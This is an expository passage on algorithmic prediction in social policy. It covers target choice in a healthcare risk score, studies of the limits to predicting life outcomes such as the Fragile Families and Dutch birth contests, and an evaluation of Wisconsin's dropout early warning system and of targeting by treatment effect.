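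Data scientists often test a target by looking at individual cases. *Measurement as Bricolage* (2025) describes how some review examples with experts in the field, who can tell whether a case is correctly labelled positive. The data scientists considered these checks necessary but not sufficient.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) offers a statistical test for one row of the table. The evaluator picks one or more acceptable stand-ins for the construct and one outcome the model should not be predicting, such as race. The evaluator then calibrates the scores separately for each outcome and compares the average errors. The model passes only if the evidence shows that it predicts every acceptable stand-in better than the outcome it should not predict. In a trial on admissions data, Coston could establish this for gender but not for race, so the result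 for race is inconclusive. The test can catch a model that mainly predicts the wrong thing, but the care-management score might well pass, because a model can predict illness much better than race and still rank Black patients too low.

### When doctors and designers mean different outcomes

Cost and illness are plainly different, but Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, argues that a mismatch can remain even when the target seems to be exactly what doctors asked for. Tal's main example is a model that a team including the computer scientist Rich Caruana trained in 1995 to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could decide whom to admit to hospital. The model had an AUC of 0.86, and there was no reason to think that anyone had miscounted the deaths. But a more readable model trained on the same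 records contained the rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, because asthma patients had received intensive treatment that made them look safe.

The doctors wanted to know who would be most likely to die if everyone received the same care, but the model predicted who would die given the care such patients usually received. Tal calls this target specification bias, a mismatch between the outcome in the records and the outcome decision-makers have in mind, which often involves hypothetical conditions.

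Better record-keeping does not remove this bias, nor does more data from the same hospital, because doctors there would still treat asthma patients more intensively. Tal proposes that doctors and designers first agree on what should be equal in the hypothetical case. They can then use medical knowledge and causal methods to estimate how far the records differ from that case.

The proposal is modelled on how physicists measure time. The official definition of the second refers to an undisturbed caesium atom, which no laboratory has, so physicists estimate how far each atomic clock departs from that ideal. The medical problem is harder because physicists can vary the conditions inside a clock and observe the effect, whereas a hospital can't withhold intensive care from asthma patients to see how many die.

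The care-management audit had a milder version of the problem. If the programme had made enrolled patients much healthier, their high scores would have looked mistaken. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore ran several checks to rule out a large effect from the programme.

### Changing the target

The main reply is that developers can choose a better target. Obermeyer and colleagues tested this by training three models in the same way on two thirds of their data, again without race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of active chronic conditions. For each model, they then looked at the 3% of patients in the remaining data with the highest scores.

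| Target | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching the prediction target from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the Black share of the selected patients, but those patients accounted for a smaller share of spending. Each model also predicted the other two targets reasonably well, so a developer who compared only accuracy could have missed how much the choice of target mattered.

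The manufacturer repeated the original audit on 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed its finding. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions in total than white patients. When the manufacturer and the researchers changed the target to a combination of health and cost, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%. The test used only records, so it didn't measure whether the change made patients healthier.

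Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, audited the choice of target again, using artificial records that Obermeyer and colleagues had generated from the originals and released. They converted the commercial score into a predicted number of chronic conditions. The predictions averaged 1.35 conditions, close to the actual average of 1.36, but they were 0.78 too low for the sickest third of the records and too high for the healthier groups.

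Black patients were more likely to be in that sickest third, where the score was too low for both races. This accounts for part of the racial gap, but a gap of 0.61 conditions remained between Black and white patients within that third. Modenesi and colleagues then compared two new models that differed only in their target. Predicting chronic conditions instead of cost narrowed the overall racial gap by 0.47 conditions, to 0.13. The cost model had also overestimated women's illnesses by 0.73 conditions more than men's, a problem that the new target removed and that a check of race alone would have missed.

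Such audits can be small. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* compared the same three targets using a method designed for small samples. It reports that data from 1,024 patients, 3% of what was available, was enough to identify the least biased target.

A count of chronic conditions is also a stand-in for health need. It gives a mild condition the same weight as a life-threatening one, and it includes only illnesses that a doctor has diagnosed. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. Laboratory results have a similar gap. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) points out that testing depends on the patient, the doctor's judgment and the resources available.

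In the earlier example, suppose doctors diagnose only 90% of the second group's illnesses. A patient with a need of 10 then appears in the records as a 9. Using cost produced a much larger error, but both errors have the same cause and hurt the same people. Black patients in the 2019 study had 4.31 outpatient visits a year and white patients had 4.94, so the true difference in illness may be larger than the recorded one. An audit that uses diagnoses as its standard can't detect this. Modenesi and colleagues acknowledge that their audit worked only because a better outcome measure than cost was available.

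Expert judgment could also fill in what the records miss. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, train a model on experts' past decisions in the kinds of cases where experts consistently agree, and on recorded outcomes in other cases. In tests on child-welfare data, this improved precision for high-risk cases that the recorded outcome had missed. But experts can agree because they share a prejudice, and the method can't distinguish this from shared knowledge.

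Wang and colleagues argue that design changes can't easily fix the flaws they list. The care-management case is evidence against this claim for one flaw, target-construct mismatch, because changing the target removed most of the measured gap without any new statistical technique. This fix was possible because hospitals already had diagnoses and test results. Fixing the mismatch is harder when the records contain nothing much closer to the construct, as when courts use re-arrest as a stand-in for crime or employers use sales as a stand-in for job performance.

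Even a perfect measure of need would not test the developers' first assumption, that the sickest patients benefit most. Some of these patients may be too ill for extra appointments to help, while patients with fewer conditions might avoid a hospital stay if a nurse called at the right time. The records don't contain the difference that enrolment would make to a patient, because each patient either joins the programme or doesn't. A hospital would have to estimate it by comparing similar patients with and without the programme, ideally by allocating some places at random.

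## Predicting life outcomes from rich survey and register data

The care-management software predicted medical spending about equally well for Black and white patients, but spending was the wrong target. Many other outcomes that institutions care about, such as a child's grades or a family's eviction, are reasonable targets, but nobody predicts them well. One way to measure these limits to prediction is to give many skilled people the same rich records and see how well the best of them do.

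### The Fragile Families Challenge

Researchers first tried to predict life outcomes from rich survey data on a large scale in 2017, using a study of children born in large American cities around 2000. The study, then called Fragile Families, deliberately included many children of unmarried parents. Between each child's birth and age 9, interviewers questioned parents, teachers and eventually the children, visited their homes and gave the children tests. The organizers held back the next round of data, collected at age 15, and used it for a contest.

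*Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reports the results of 160 teams' attempts to predict six outcomes for families when the child was 15: the child's GPA, the child's grit (perseverance, measured by a questionnaire), eviction, material hardship, whether the child's main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. Each team received 12,942 variables about 4,242 families, plus the age-15 outcomes for half of them, and had to predict those outcomes for other families.

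The best entries had an R-squared of about 0.2 for GPA and material hardship and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. An R-squared of 0.2 means the typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is only 11% smaller than if the team had guessed the average for everyone.

For a yes-or-no outcome, if the predictions are calibrated, R-squared also equals the average predicted risk for people who have the outcome minus the average for people who don't. About 6% of the families in the training data experienced eviction, according to *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach for quantifying predictive accuracy with binary outcomes*. With an R-squared of 0.05, calibrated predictions would average about 11% for the families who later faced eviction and just under 6% for the others.

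The organizers also fitted a regression with just four variables, which an expert had picked: the mother's race or ethnicity, education and marital status at the child's birth, and the same outcome, or something close to it, when the child was 9. The best entries were only somewhat more accurate than this regression, and many were less accurate.

The teams used many different methods, but their predictions differed less from each other than the best predictions differed from the actual outcomes. Combining the predictions barely helped. All the teams did badly on the same families, who tended to have unusual outcomes, such as very high or low grades or an eviction. An agency that wants to prevent evictions would most want to find those families.

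### Nearly 500 outcomes

Six outcomes are too few to show whether lives are hard to predict in general. In *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds ...*, Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) therefore used data from the same study to predict 484 outcomes at age 15 from more than 15,000 features recorded by age 9. They trained up to 15,160 models per outcome on half of the families (2,121), using common methods including regressions, decision trees and neural networks. They are keeping the other half for a final check.

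With so many models and so few families, some models will do well by luck. Cantrell and colleagues therefore chose the winning model on one part of the data and measured its accuracy on another. For the outcomes the 2017 teams also predicted, their winning models were about as accurate as the contest's.

The median R-squared across the 484 outcomes was 0.03. For 31% of outcomes, the winning model was no better than guessing the average.

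Cantrell and colleagues also measured skill, a term from weather forecasting for how much a complex forecast improves on a simple one, such as predicting that tomorrow's weather will match today's. Their simple forecast was a regression on the single feature most closely related to the outcome. The median gain in R-squared over this regression was 0.01. Even among the most predictable tenth of outcomes, where the median R-squared was 0.35, the median gain was 0.06. For 31% of all outcomes, the one-feature regression beat the selected model. The regression had been one of the candidates, but with so little data the selection procedure often picked a worse model.

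The most predictable outcome was whether the child's caregiver was married to the other biological parent, with an R-squared of 0.63. Height reached 0.62, body mass index 0.59, skin colour 0.58 and household income 0.53. Complex models seemed to have an advantage in predicting height only because the regression they were compared with used a single feature, the child's sex, and reached 0.33. When Cantrell and colleagues added the child's height percentile at age 9, the regression also reached 0.62.

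Outcomes that concerned only a parent had a median R-squared of 0.11, compared with 0.02 for those that concerned only the child. Scales that combine several answers were also easier to predict than single answers, probably because random errors partly cancel out.

The median of 0.03 is a poor guide to how well a real system would work, because it depends on which outcomes the interviewers happened to record. The 484 outcomes include how many school days a week a teenager eats breakfast and whether the home is dark inside. Agencies also often predict weeks or months ahead instead of six years, and use records on many more people. But Cantrell and colleagues tested their models on children of the same age in the same years, whereas an agency has to apply its model to later cases. The small gain over using one feature is more worrying, because the gain is small even for the outcomes that are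 easiest to predict.

### Births in the Netherlands

*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues, 2026) reports a contest that tested whether records on a country's whole population make predictions much better, as they should if the number of families was the main problem. The contest ran in the Netherlands from April to October 2024. Entrants had to use information up to the end of 2020 to predict which residents aged 18 to 45 would have or adopt a child between 2021 and 2023.

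In the first phase, 147 participants submitted 69 models trained on a national survey, which covers health, personality, relationships and whether people intend to have children. In the second phase, 12 teams used government registers of income, work, education, housing and family ties.

| | Survey | Registers |
|---|---|---|
| People in the training data with known outcomes | 987 | About 4 million |
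| Share who had a child | 22% | 15% |
| Best model's precision | 91% | 55% |
| Best model's recall | 66% | 64% |
| Best model's F1 | 0.76 | 0.59 |
| F1 of a regression on stated intentions | 0.64 | No data on intentions |
| F1 of a regression on basic demographic facts | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| F1 of predicting a child for everyone | 0.36 | 0.26 |

Both winners were gradient-boosted decision trees, an established method that adds up the predictions of many small flowcharts, each of which corrects errors left by the earlier ones. Two more advanced models were also tested on the register data, a transformer trained on sequences of life events and a large language model fine-tuned on life histories written in ordinary language. Both reached an F1 of 0.57.

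The best models' F1 scores were three times that of the demographic regression, which used age, sex, education, partnership and existing children. This comparison overstates their advantage, because predicting a child for everyone also beats the regression, as the last row of the table shows. The regression predicted a birth only if its probability was above 50%, a poor cut-off for F1 when the outcome is uncommon, whereas several teams had tuned their cut-offs to maximize F1.

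A regression that used only whether and when people intended to have a child was a harder baseline to beat. It scored 0.64, and only 38% of the survey models did better. When Sivak and colleagues retrained two of the strongest models without the answers about intentions, both performed much worse.

The survey model scored higher partly because the outcome was more common in its data, which tends to raise F1. After Sivak and colleagues matched the base rates, the survey model scored 0.63, only slightly above the register model's 0.59. But the register model also made larger errors when they tested both models on the same people. Records on four million people predicted the outcome no better than a survey of about a thousand that included a question about their plans.

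### A ceiling set by biology

Even a perfect model would get some births wrong, because conception depends partly on chance. Sivak and colleagues estimated how many by simulating a population in which births depend only on chance and three facts about each person: their age, whether they have a partner, and whether they intend to have a child within three years. They took these facts from 1,231 women in the survey.

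In the simulation, everyone who has a partner and wants a child tries to conceive every month. For each woman, the simulation randomly draws a monthly chance of conceiving and an age at which she becomes sterile from published distributions. Each pregnancy may end in a loss. People with partners who don't want a child have one only if contraception fails, and people without partners have none.

A woman who started trying to conceive in January 2021 had about 27 months to do so if she was to give birth by the end of 2023. If her monthly chance of conceiving was 20%, she was almost certain to conceive in time. If it was 5%, her chance of not conceiving in time was 0.95²⁷, or 25%, so two women with identical records and fertility can have different outcomes.

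Sivak and colleagues then used the three facts to fit a logistic regression to part of the simulated population and tested it on the rest. These facts are all there is to know about the simulated people, so the remaining errors come from chance, and the regression's F1 is the ceiling.

The ceiling falls as the share of births that result from failed contraception rises. If this share is *s*, the simulation adds *s*/(1 − *s*) accidental births for every planned one. With a share of 1%, the ceiling is 0.94 for the survey and 0.96 for the registers. With 17%, the estimated share of Dutch births that are unplanned, it is 0.86 and 0.88.

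No model can pick out the accidental births in this simulation, so recall cannot exceed 99% in the first case or 83% in the second. The survey's ceilings then imply a precision of about 89% in both cases, so roughly one in nine predicted births doesn't happen. The best survey model already had a precision of 91% on its test sample of 395 people. Nearly all of its shortfall therefore comes from people who had a child when it predicted they wouldn't.

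The true ceiling could be lower or higher. The simulated people never separate, postpone trying for a child or change their minds, all of which make real births harder to predict. Sivak and colleagues therefore think they have probably underestimated the role of chance. But the simulation treats differences in fertility between women of the same age as luck, and medical or genetic data might help predict some of those differences.

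An earlier study, *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems* (2016), simulated how posts spread on Twitter and found the same sensitivity to assumptions. High accuracy was possible in theory, but slight uncertainty about the quality of the shared content substantially reduced the maximum achievable accuracy.

### Where the errors come from

Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, split prediction error into two parts. Let *X* be everything the records contain about a person, *Y* the outcome and *f*(*X*) the prediction. Then

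E[(*Y* − *f*(*X*))²] = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + E[(*f*(*X*) − E[*Y* | *X*])²],

where E means the average. The first term on the right, irreducible error, is how much outcomes vary among people with identical records. The second, learning error, is how far the prediction is from those people's average outcome.

Suppose that half of the children with a certain record have a GPA of 2.0 and half have 3.6. Their average is 2.8, and the irreducible error is 0.8² = 0.64. If a model predicts 3.0 for all of them, the learning error is 0.2² = 0.04, and the total is 0.68. A better algorithm could remove only the 0.04. Reducing the rest would require new information that distinguishes the two groups.

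To find out what such facts might be, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 families from the American study. They chose many children whose grades were far from what the contest's most accurate model had predicted. The lead interviewer in each conversation did not know the child's actual or predicted grades.

Some of the decisive events happened after age 9, when the last records used for prediction were collected. Bella (the names are pseudonyms) had a happy childhood, but her father died, her mother became depressed, and Bella eventually dropped out of school. Charles had a predicted GPA of 3.15 but an actual GPA of 1.75. He attended an online school, and during the term when his GPA was measured, he worked in the basement, where he often played video games. His mother sent him back upstairs, and his grades recovered.

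In other cases, the important facts already existed but the interviewers had not recorded them, or had recorded them too crudely. Lola's GPA was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. When she was small and her mother was involved in illegal activities, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning. Hennessey's GPA was 1.25, well below the predicted 2.71. At age 9, she had told the study she was "not very close" to her mother, the lowest of four possible answers. That answer did not show that they fought physically or that her mother sometimes threw her out.

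Such stories can't prove what caused a child's grades, because other children lose a parent and still do well at school. For the same reason, recording these events might improve predictions less than we might expect from the stories. Lundberg and colleagues did not find a small set of missing facts that they thought would have made the predictions much better.

More data can mean more people or more facts about each person. Adding people reduces learning error but leaves irreducible error unchanged. Collecting more facts about each person reduces irreducible error, but it can increase learning error because the model has more to learn from the same number of people. A model that uses 1,000 features and allows every pair of them to interact has 1,000 + (1,000 × 999)/2 = 500,500 quantities to estimate, while surveys that follow people for years rarely include more than a few thousand participants.

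The Dutch contest gives some idea of how much each cause of error matters.

| Cause of error | Example | What would reduce it | Evidence from the Dutch contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | A conception that takes three years instead of one | Predicting less far ahead | Reproductive chance alone limits F1 to between 0.86 and 0.96 |
| Unmeasured facts | Lola's neighbour | New questions or new kinds of records | Intentions alone gave an F1 of 0.64 |
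| Too few people | 2,121 families and thousands of features | Larger samples | Gains became marginal beyond about 100,000 people in the registers |
| Weak methods | A straight line fitted to a curved relationship | Better algorithms | Very different methods reached similar scores |

For births, chance and unmeasured facts seem to matter more than sample size or methods. The evidence is weakest for methods, since the teams' similar scores could also mean that they all failed to extract the same information. The five best register models all missed the same 21% of the people who had a child. The contest took place in 2024, so it didn't test newer models on these records.

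### Language models and life stories

Several researchers think low scores result from poor use of the data. A conventional model turns a life into a row of numbers and loses much of the order in which things happened. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023), in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, instead treated a life as a text. In their model, life2vec, each diagnosis, job or change in income becomes a short sentence in an artificial language. They built it from Danish registers of about six million people, covering 2008 to 2015. They first trained the model to fill in hidden words and recognize the right order of events, and then to predict which people aged 30 to 55 would die within four years.

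Life2vec scored 0.41 on a version of the Matthews correlation, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This was 11% better than the comparison models, which included life tables and simpler neural networks. Savcisens and colleagues concluded that accurate predictions about individuals are possible, but 0.41 is far from perfect, even if early death is hard to predict. Some of the performance is also due to the data. They acknowledge this for a second task, predicting answers to personality questions, where a simpler network picked up some of the same signal. The transformer that came slightly behind the decision trees in the Dutch contest was a fine-tuned life2vec.

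A language model needs data on fewer people because it has already learned from other text how jobs, illnesses and school certificates relate to each other. In *LifeSentence*, Liu, Xi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Mistral Small 3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, on the life histories of 52,485 people from a long-running German survey. They then gave it the first part of another person's history and had it predict the next event and the age at which it would happen. It got both right 35.3% of the time, compared with 15.0% for boosted decision trees, the best competing method. For the type of event alone, the model was right 61.6% of the time and the trees 58.2%, so most of the model's advantage was in predicting the timing.

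This is a large improvement, but on an easier question than the one in the American contest. The test assumes that another event follows and asks which one, whereas an agency usually wants to know whether a particular event will happen by a certain date. Some events also follow almost automatically, such as the end of military service after its start. Where a person had no record of early retirement, the researchers entered a retirement at 67, a rule that a model can learn. They also split the data by person, not household, so one spouse may be in the training data and the other in the test data, with the same wedding and births in both records. The Dutch organizers kept households together to avoid this kind of leak. The model produces a single future for each person, without calibrated probabilities, and Liu and colleagues say that it needs a measure of uncertainty before anyone applies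 it to individuals.

The most impressive result comes from a new source of data, children's essays. In 1969, 11-year-olds in a British study of people born in one week of 1958 wrote essays of about 250 words imagining their lives at 25. Wolfram (2025), in *Large language models predict cognition and education ...*, used a language model to turn each of 10,511 essays into 1,536 numbers, added several hundred measures of vocabulary, grammar and style, and predicted how much education the writers would have by age 33. The essays predicted this about as well as teachers' assessments did and better than genetic data. All three together explained 38% of the differences in education.

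That is about twice the best result for GPA in the American contest, over a much longer period. Years of schooling may be easier to predict than one term's grades, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable. But Wolfram also built a simple model from the usual social facts, like the one in the American contest, and it did about as badly on the British data. Using numbers from a newer language model instead of the older one gave much the same results. Both findings suggest that the essays contained information that standard survey questions had missed.

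### Whether anyone can know the limit

A low score is compatible with both explanations for a failed prediction described in *Exploring limits to prediction in complex social systems*. Either more effort and ingenuity would have fixed the prediction, or even a theoretically perfect one could have done no better.

Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, argue that nobody can tell which explanation is right. They trace the error in one person's prediction to four sources: missing or badly measured facts, a badly measured outcome, an imperfect model, and true randomness. Research can reduce the first three, but researchers cannot know when only randomness remains. By this standard, much of the error that Lundberg and colleagues call irreducible could be reduced by collecting more information, for example by asking about Lola's neighbour.

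The Dutch simulation partly answers this argument, because it estimates chance from medical research instead of from what the models failed to predict. But Sivak and colleagues accept that better knowledge of reproduction might make some of what they count as chance measurable, though they doubt that anyone will collect the necessary data, such as measurements of events inside cells.

In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that the American contest could show life outcomes to be inherently unpredictable only if its models came close to the best possible use of the data, and if neither missing facts nor a badly defined outcome explained the low scores. They find that the contest meets neither condition, because it had few families relative to its 12,942 variables and later interviews uncovered missing facts. It also followed disadvantaged families through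 adolescence, an unusually changeable time of life. Some other outcomes are more predictable. They cite an R-squared of 0.53 for the hourly wages of people in their forties, and school dropout proved fairly predictable in Wisconsin.

They conclude more narrowly that predictions from the data typically available are very likely to be poor overall, especially for young and marginalized people. This is the conclusion that matters for institutions. A child-welfare office, for example, has to decide with the records it has now, even if better records might have allowed a good prediction.

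Predictions of life outcomes could still improve. In the Dutch and British studies, the most useful information came from asking people about their plans or having them write about their future, which an institution could do without a complex model. But their answers would be less reliable if they knew that a decision depended on them.

Salganik and colleagues advise policymakers to check whether the accuracy they can achieve is good enough for the decision at hand, and whether a complex model beats a simple one by enough to justify using it. The second check takes little effort and can show that the complex model is no more accurate. For example, a formula with two features was as accurate as the COMPAS score that American courts use to assess defendants.

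## Wisconsin's school dropout warnings

Dropping out of school is easier to predict than most of the outcomes in the American and Dutch contests. By 2015, more than half of American public schools had some kind of early warning system for it. Wisconsin scored students across the state for about a decade, and researchers can use its records to check whether the predictions were right and, separately, whether they helped anyone graduate.

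The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin’s Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* traces the state's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) to a refused request for money. In 2011 Wisconsin's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) asked for $20 million to send directly to struggling districts. The governor instead cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million. The DPI turned to technology and began piloting DEWS in 2012.

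### What schools received

DEWS gave students in grades 6 to 9 a score from 0 to 100 for their chance of graduating within four years of starting high school. Wisconsin DPI's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, the official guide to the scores, lists the main inputs as the previous year's attendance, suspensions and expulsions, moves between schools, and results in state English and mathematics tests. The models also used information about the student's school and demographics, including race, gender and whether the family's income was low enough to qualify for free or reduced-price lunches.

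Each score came with a margin of error, usually about 3 points, and the DPI set a threshold of 78.5. Students were labeled high risk (red) if their score plus the margin was below the threshold, low risk (green) if their score minus the margin was above it, and moderate risk (yellow) otherwise. With a margin of 3, students scoring below 75.5 were labeled red.

The main users were high school counselors, who used the scores to sort new ninth-graders. The DPI advised schools to act immediately on red labels and look at yellow ones afterwards, but didn't require it. It also advised staff to treat the score as a starting point and combine it with more recent local information. Each school decided how to respond to a red label, such as with counseling or tutoring.

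Districts varied widely in how they used the warnings. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) found that about two thirds of districts logged in at least once a year between 2018 and 2021, though logging in is only weak evidence of use. "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out,'" one superintendent told The Markup. Middle schools in the city of Racine once used the scores to pick students for a programme that included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom.

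### How well the scores ranked students

Perdomo and colleagues compared the eighth-grade scores of about 215,000 students with what happened to them later.

| Label | Share of students | Graduated on time |
|---|---|---|
| Low risk (green) | 83% | Nearly 97% |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 6% | 83% |
| High risk (red) | 11% | Under 70% |

DEWS had an AUC of 0.80, so it ranked students much better than guessing would. The Markup reported that when DEWS predicted that a student wouldn't graduate, it was wrong nearly three quarters of the time. These findings are compatible because a red label meant only that a student's estimated chance of graduating was below about 75%, and most students labelled red do graduate. Students labelled red failed to graduate on time about ten times as often as those labelled green.

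The labels still missed many students. The table implies that of every 1,000 students, about 33 labeled red, 10 labeled yellow and 25 labeled green didn't graduate on time. A school that helped only red students would have reached about half of the students who needed help.

The scores were also too pessimistic, and more so for some groups. Among students with an 80% graduation rate, white students had scores of around 35 and non-white students had scores closer to 60. A counselor who started with the lowest scores would have reached the white students first, although both groups were equally likely to drop out. The Markup found higher error rates for Black and Hispanic students. Both findings can be true if an error means a red label for a student who later graduates, because groups with lower graduation rates have more low scores.

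### Did a red label help?

We can't answer this by comparing the graduation rates of red and green students. Red students were at greater risk to begin with, so they would graduate less often even if the label brought them a lot of useful help. The cleanest test would be to randomly give a red label to half of the students with the same score. Nobody did that, but the threshold produced something close to it.

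Suppose two students have scores of 75.4 and 75.6, both with a margin of 3. Adding the margin gives 78.4 and 78.6, so the first student is labeled red and the second yellow. A day's illness could account for the difference in scores, so students just below the cut-off should be nearly identical, on average, to students just above it, except for the label. If graduation rates jump at the cut-off, the likely cause is the label and whatever schools did because of it. This method is called regression discontinuity.

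Even within a narrow band, students with higher scores graduate more often, so comparing the average on each side would be slightly unfair. Researchers instead fit a straight line to each side and measure the gap between the lines at the cut-off. Let *u* be the score plus its margin, *t* the threshold, and *D* equal 1 for red students and 0 for yellow ones. The fitted chance of graduating is

*a* + *τD* + *b*(*u* − *t*) + *cD*(*u* − *t*).

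At the cut-off, *u* − *t* is zero, so the lines differ by *τ*, which is the estimated effect of the red label.

Perdomo and colleagues applied this to 1,888 students within one point of the threshold, in districts that used the system. They first checked that scores didn't bunch on one side, as they might if someone had manipulated them, and that students on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. A red label instead of a yellow one raised the chance of graduating on time by an estimated 4.8 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2 to 11.6. The estimate was 5.7 points when they halved the range of scores around the threshold and 2.4 when they doubled it, and both intervals included zero. The estimated effect of a yellow label instead of a green one was 2.2 points, also with an interval that included zero.

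These results make a gain of more than about 12 points or a loss of more than about 2 unlikely. They do not rule out zero or a gain of 4.8 points, which would matter. If all red students gained that much, a year group of 65,000 would have about 340 more graduates. The Markup wrote that the researchers had found "no effect", which is stronger than the evidence supports. García Mathewson's later article, *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report*, correctly said that the researchers could not rule out a zero increase.

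The estimate also applies only to students near the cut-off. A student with a score of 30 might respond to help differently. The estimate compares students labeled red with students labeled yellow, so it does not measure the overall effect of using DEWS. If a school gave both groups the same help, the estimate would show no effect even if the help worked well. If a school had a fixed number of tutoring places and moved some from yellow students to red ones, the gap between the groups would include the yellow students' loss and overstate the benefit.

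### Why an accurate ranking can pick the wrong students

The result may be unclear because schools lacked the staff and guidance to act on the labels. It may also be that the highest-risk students are not those who benefit most from help.

Suppose a district has 100 tutoring places. It can give them to students with a 60% risk of dropping out, whom tutoring helps by 2 percentage points, or to students with a 30% risk, whom it helps by 10. Tutoring would reduce the expected number of dropouts from 60 to 58 in the first group, or from 30 to 20 in the second. Ranking by risk gives every place to the first group, so it prevents eight fewer dropouts, on average, than tutoring the second group would. A more accurate risk score wouldn't help, because the ranking in this example is already correct.

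This is the prediction-intervention gap in its simplest form. The district needs to know the treatment effect of tutoring. If *Y*(1) is the outcome with tutoring and *Y*(0) the outcome without it, the average effect for students with characteristics *x* is

*τ*(*x*) = E[*Y*(1) − *Y*(0) | *X* = *x*].

A risk score estimates how similar students fared with whatever help schools gave them in the past, not how much tutoring would help a student. As with the care-management programme, no record shows the same person's outcomes both with and without help. But a district that assigns some tutoring at random can estimate its effects and then offer it to the students likely to benefit most.

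Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, used an experiment with over 53,000 community college students in New York to compare the two ways of targeting. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. In 2017 and 2018, the City University of New York and the research group ideas42 sent randomly chosen students extra texts and emails urging them to renew by the June deadline. The reminders raised the share who renewed by the deadline from 37% to 43% in the first year and from 38% to 50% in the second.

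The researchers then asked which students to remind if the college could remind only some of them. The common approach of reminding those predicted to be least likely to renew did very poorly. Reminding the students most likely to renew worked well, and the best policy started with students in the middle and left the least likely until last. In 2017, reminding half the students under that policy would have achieved about 75% of the benefit of reminding everyone, compared with 50% for a random half.

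A reminder is a small push, so it may help most when people are already close to acting. The best-performing models reflected this by assuming that a reminder multiplies everyone's odds of renewing by the same amount, which makes the gain largest for students with a middling chance of renewing. If a reminder multiplies the odds by 1.5, a 10% chance rises to about 14%, a 50% chance to 60%, and a 90% chance to about 93%.

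Targeting by effect is also difficult, because effects are much harder to estimate than risks. Athey and colleagues first used a causal forest, which combines thousands of decision trees to find groups of students who respond differently. Its estimates were noisy, even with tens of thousands of students and random assignment. Targeting with the forest still beat choosing students at random, but simpler models that started from each student's predicted chance of renewing did substantially better.

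Schools may still have good reason to focus on their highest-risk students, despite the finding about reminders. Those students might gain more than others from months of tutoring or a mentor, and there are moral reasons to help the worst off even when others would gain more, as there are with cash aid for the poor. The experiment shows that the relationship between risk and benefit has to be measured, and Wisconsin's records don't measure it.

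### Scoring schools instead of students

Perdomo and colleagues also asked whether the state needed individual scores. They trained two models on the same 80% of students. One used all the data, including each student's tests, absences and race. The other used only facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending and local incomes, so it couldn't distinguish between classmates. They then looked at the 11% of the remaining students that each model rated most at risk.

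| | Individual and school data | School and district data only |
|---|---|---|
| Graduated on time | 61% | 68% |
| Average attendance | 88% | 91% |
| Test scores below the state average | About 1.1 standard deviations | About 0.7 standard deviations |
| Male | 63% | 52.5% |

The individual model found students at somewhat higher risk than the simpler method did. But if an intervention adds 5 percentage points to any student's chance of graduating, it helps a student with a 68% chance as much as one with a 61% chance. It is wasted only on students who are almost certain to graduate anyway, and both methods largely avoid them. Perdomo and colleagues conclude that the simpler method would raise the state's graduation rate just as much.

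That conclusion assumes that every student gains equally from help. If help instead prevented one dropout in ten, 100 places would prevent 3.9 dropouts with individual scores and 3.2 with school data, a difference of about a fifth. But the gain could be larger for students nearer to graduating, which would favour the school data. The Wisconsin results don't show which assumption is right, so nobody has shown that the individual scores were worth their extra cost.

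School-level targeting works as well as it does because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools account for 10% of its dropouts. More than two thirds of the students at those five schools are Black or Hispanic, and over 90% qualify for free or reduced-price lunches. Targeting schools also allows remedies that a state can't give to one student, such as smaller classes. And it avoids using an individual child's race. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union told García Mathewson that using race this way could violate civil rights if the labels stigmatize students without helping them.

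The main drawback of targeting by school is that it misses struggling students in successful districts. About 10% of the test students were outside the school-based high-risk group even though the individual model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Their schools have fewer struggling students, so staff may have more time for each one. Perdomo and colleagues also warn against assuming that the results would hold in a place like New York City.

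### When better predictions are worth paying for

An agency with spare money can improve its predictions or help more people. Perdomo (2023), in *The Relative Value of Prediction in Algorithmic Decision Making*, works out which does more good. Let *α* be the share of people the agency can help, and *γ*² the share of the variation in benefits that its model explains. If the benefits follow a bell curve and a linear model, then

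(gain from a small increase in access) ÷ (gain from a small improvement in prediction) = *γ*/*α*.

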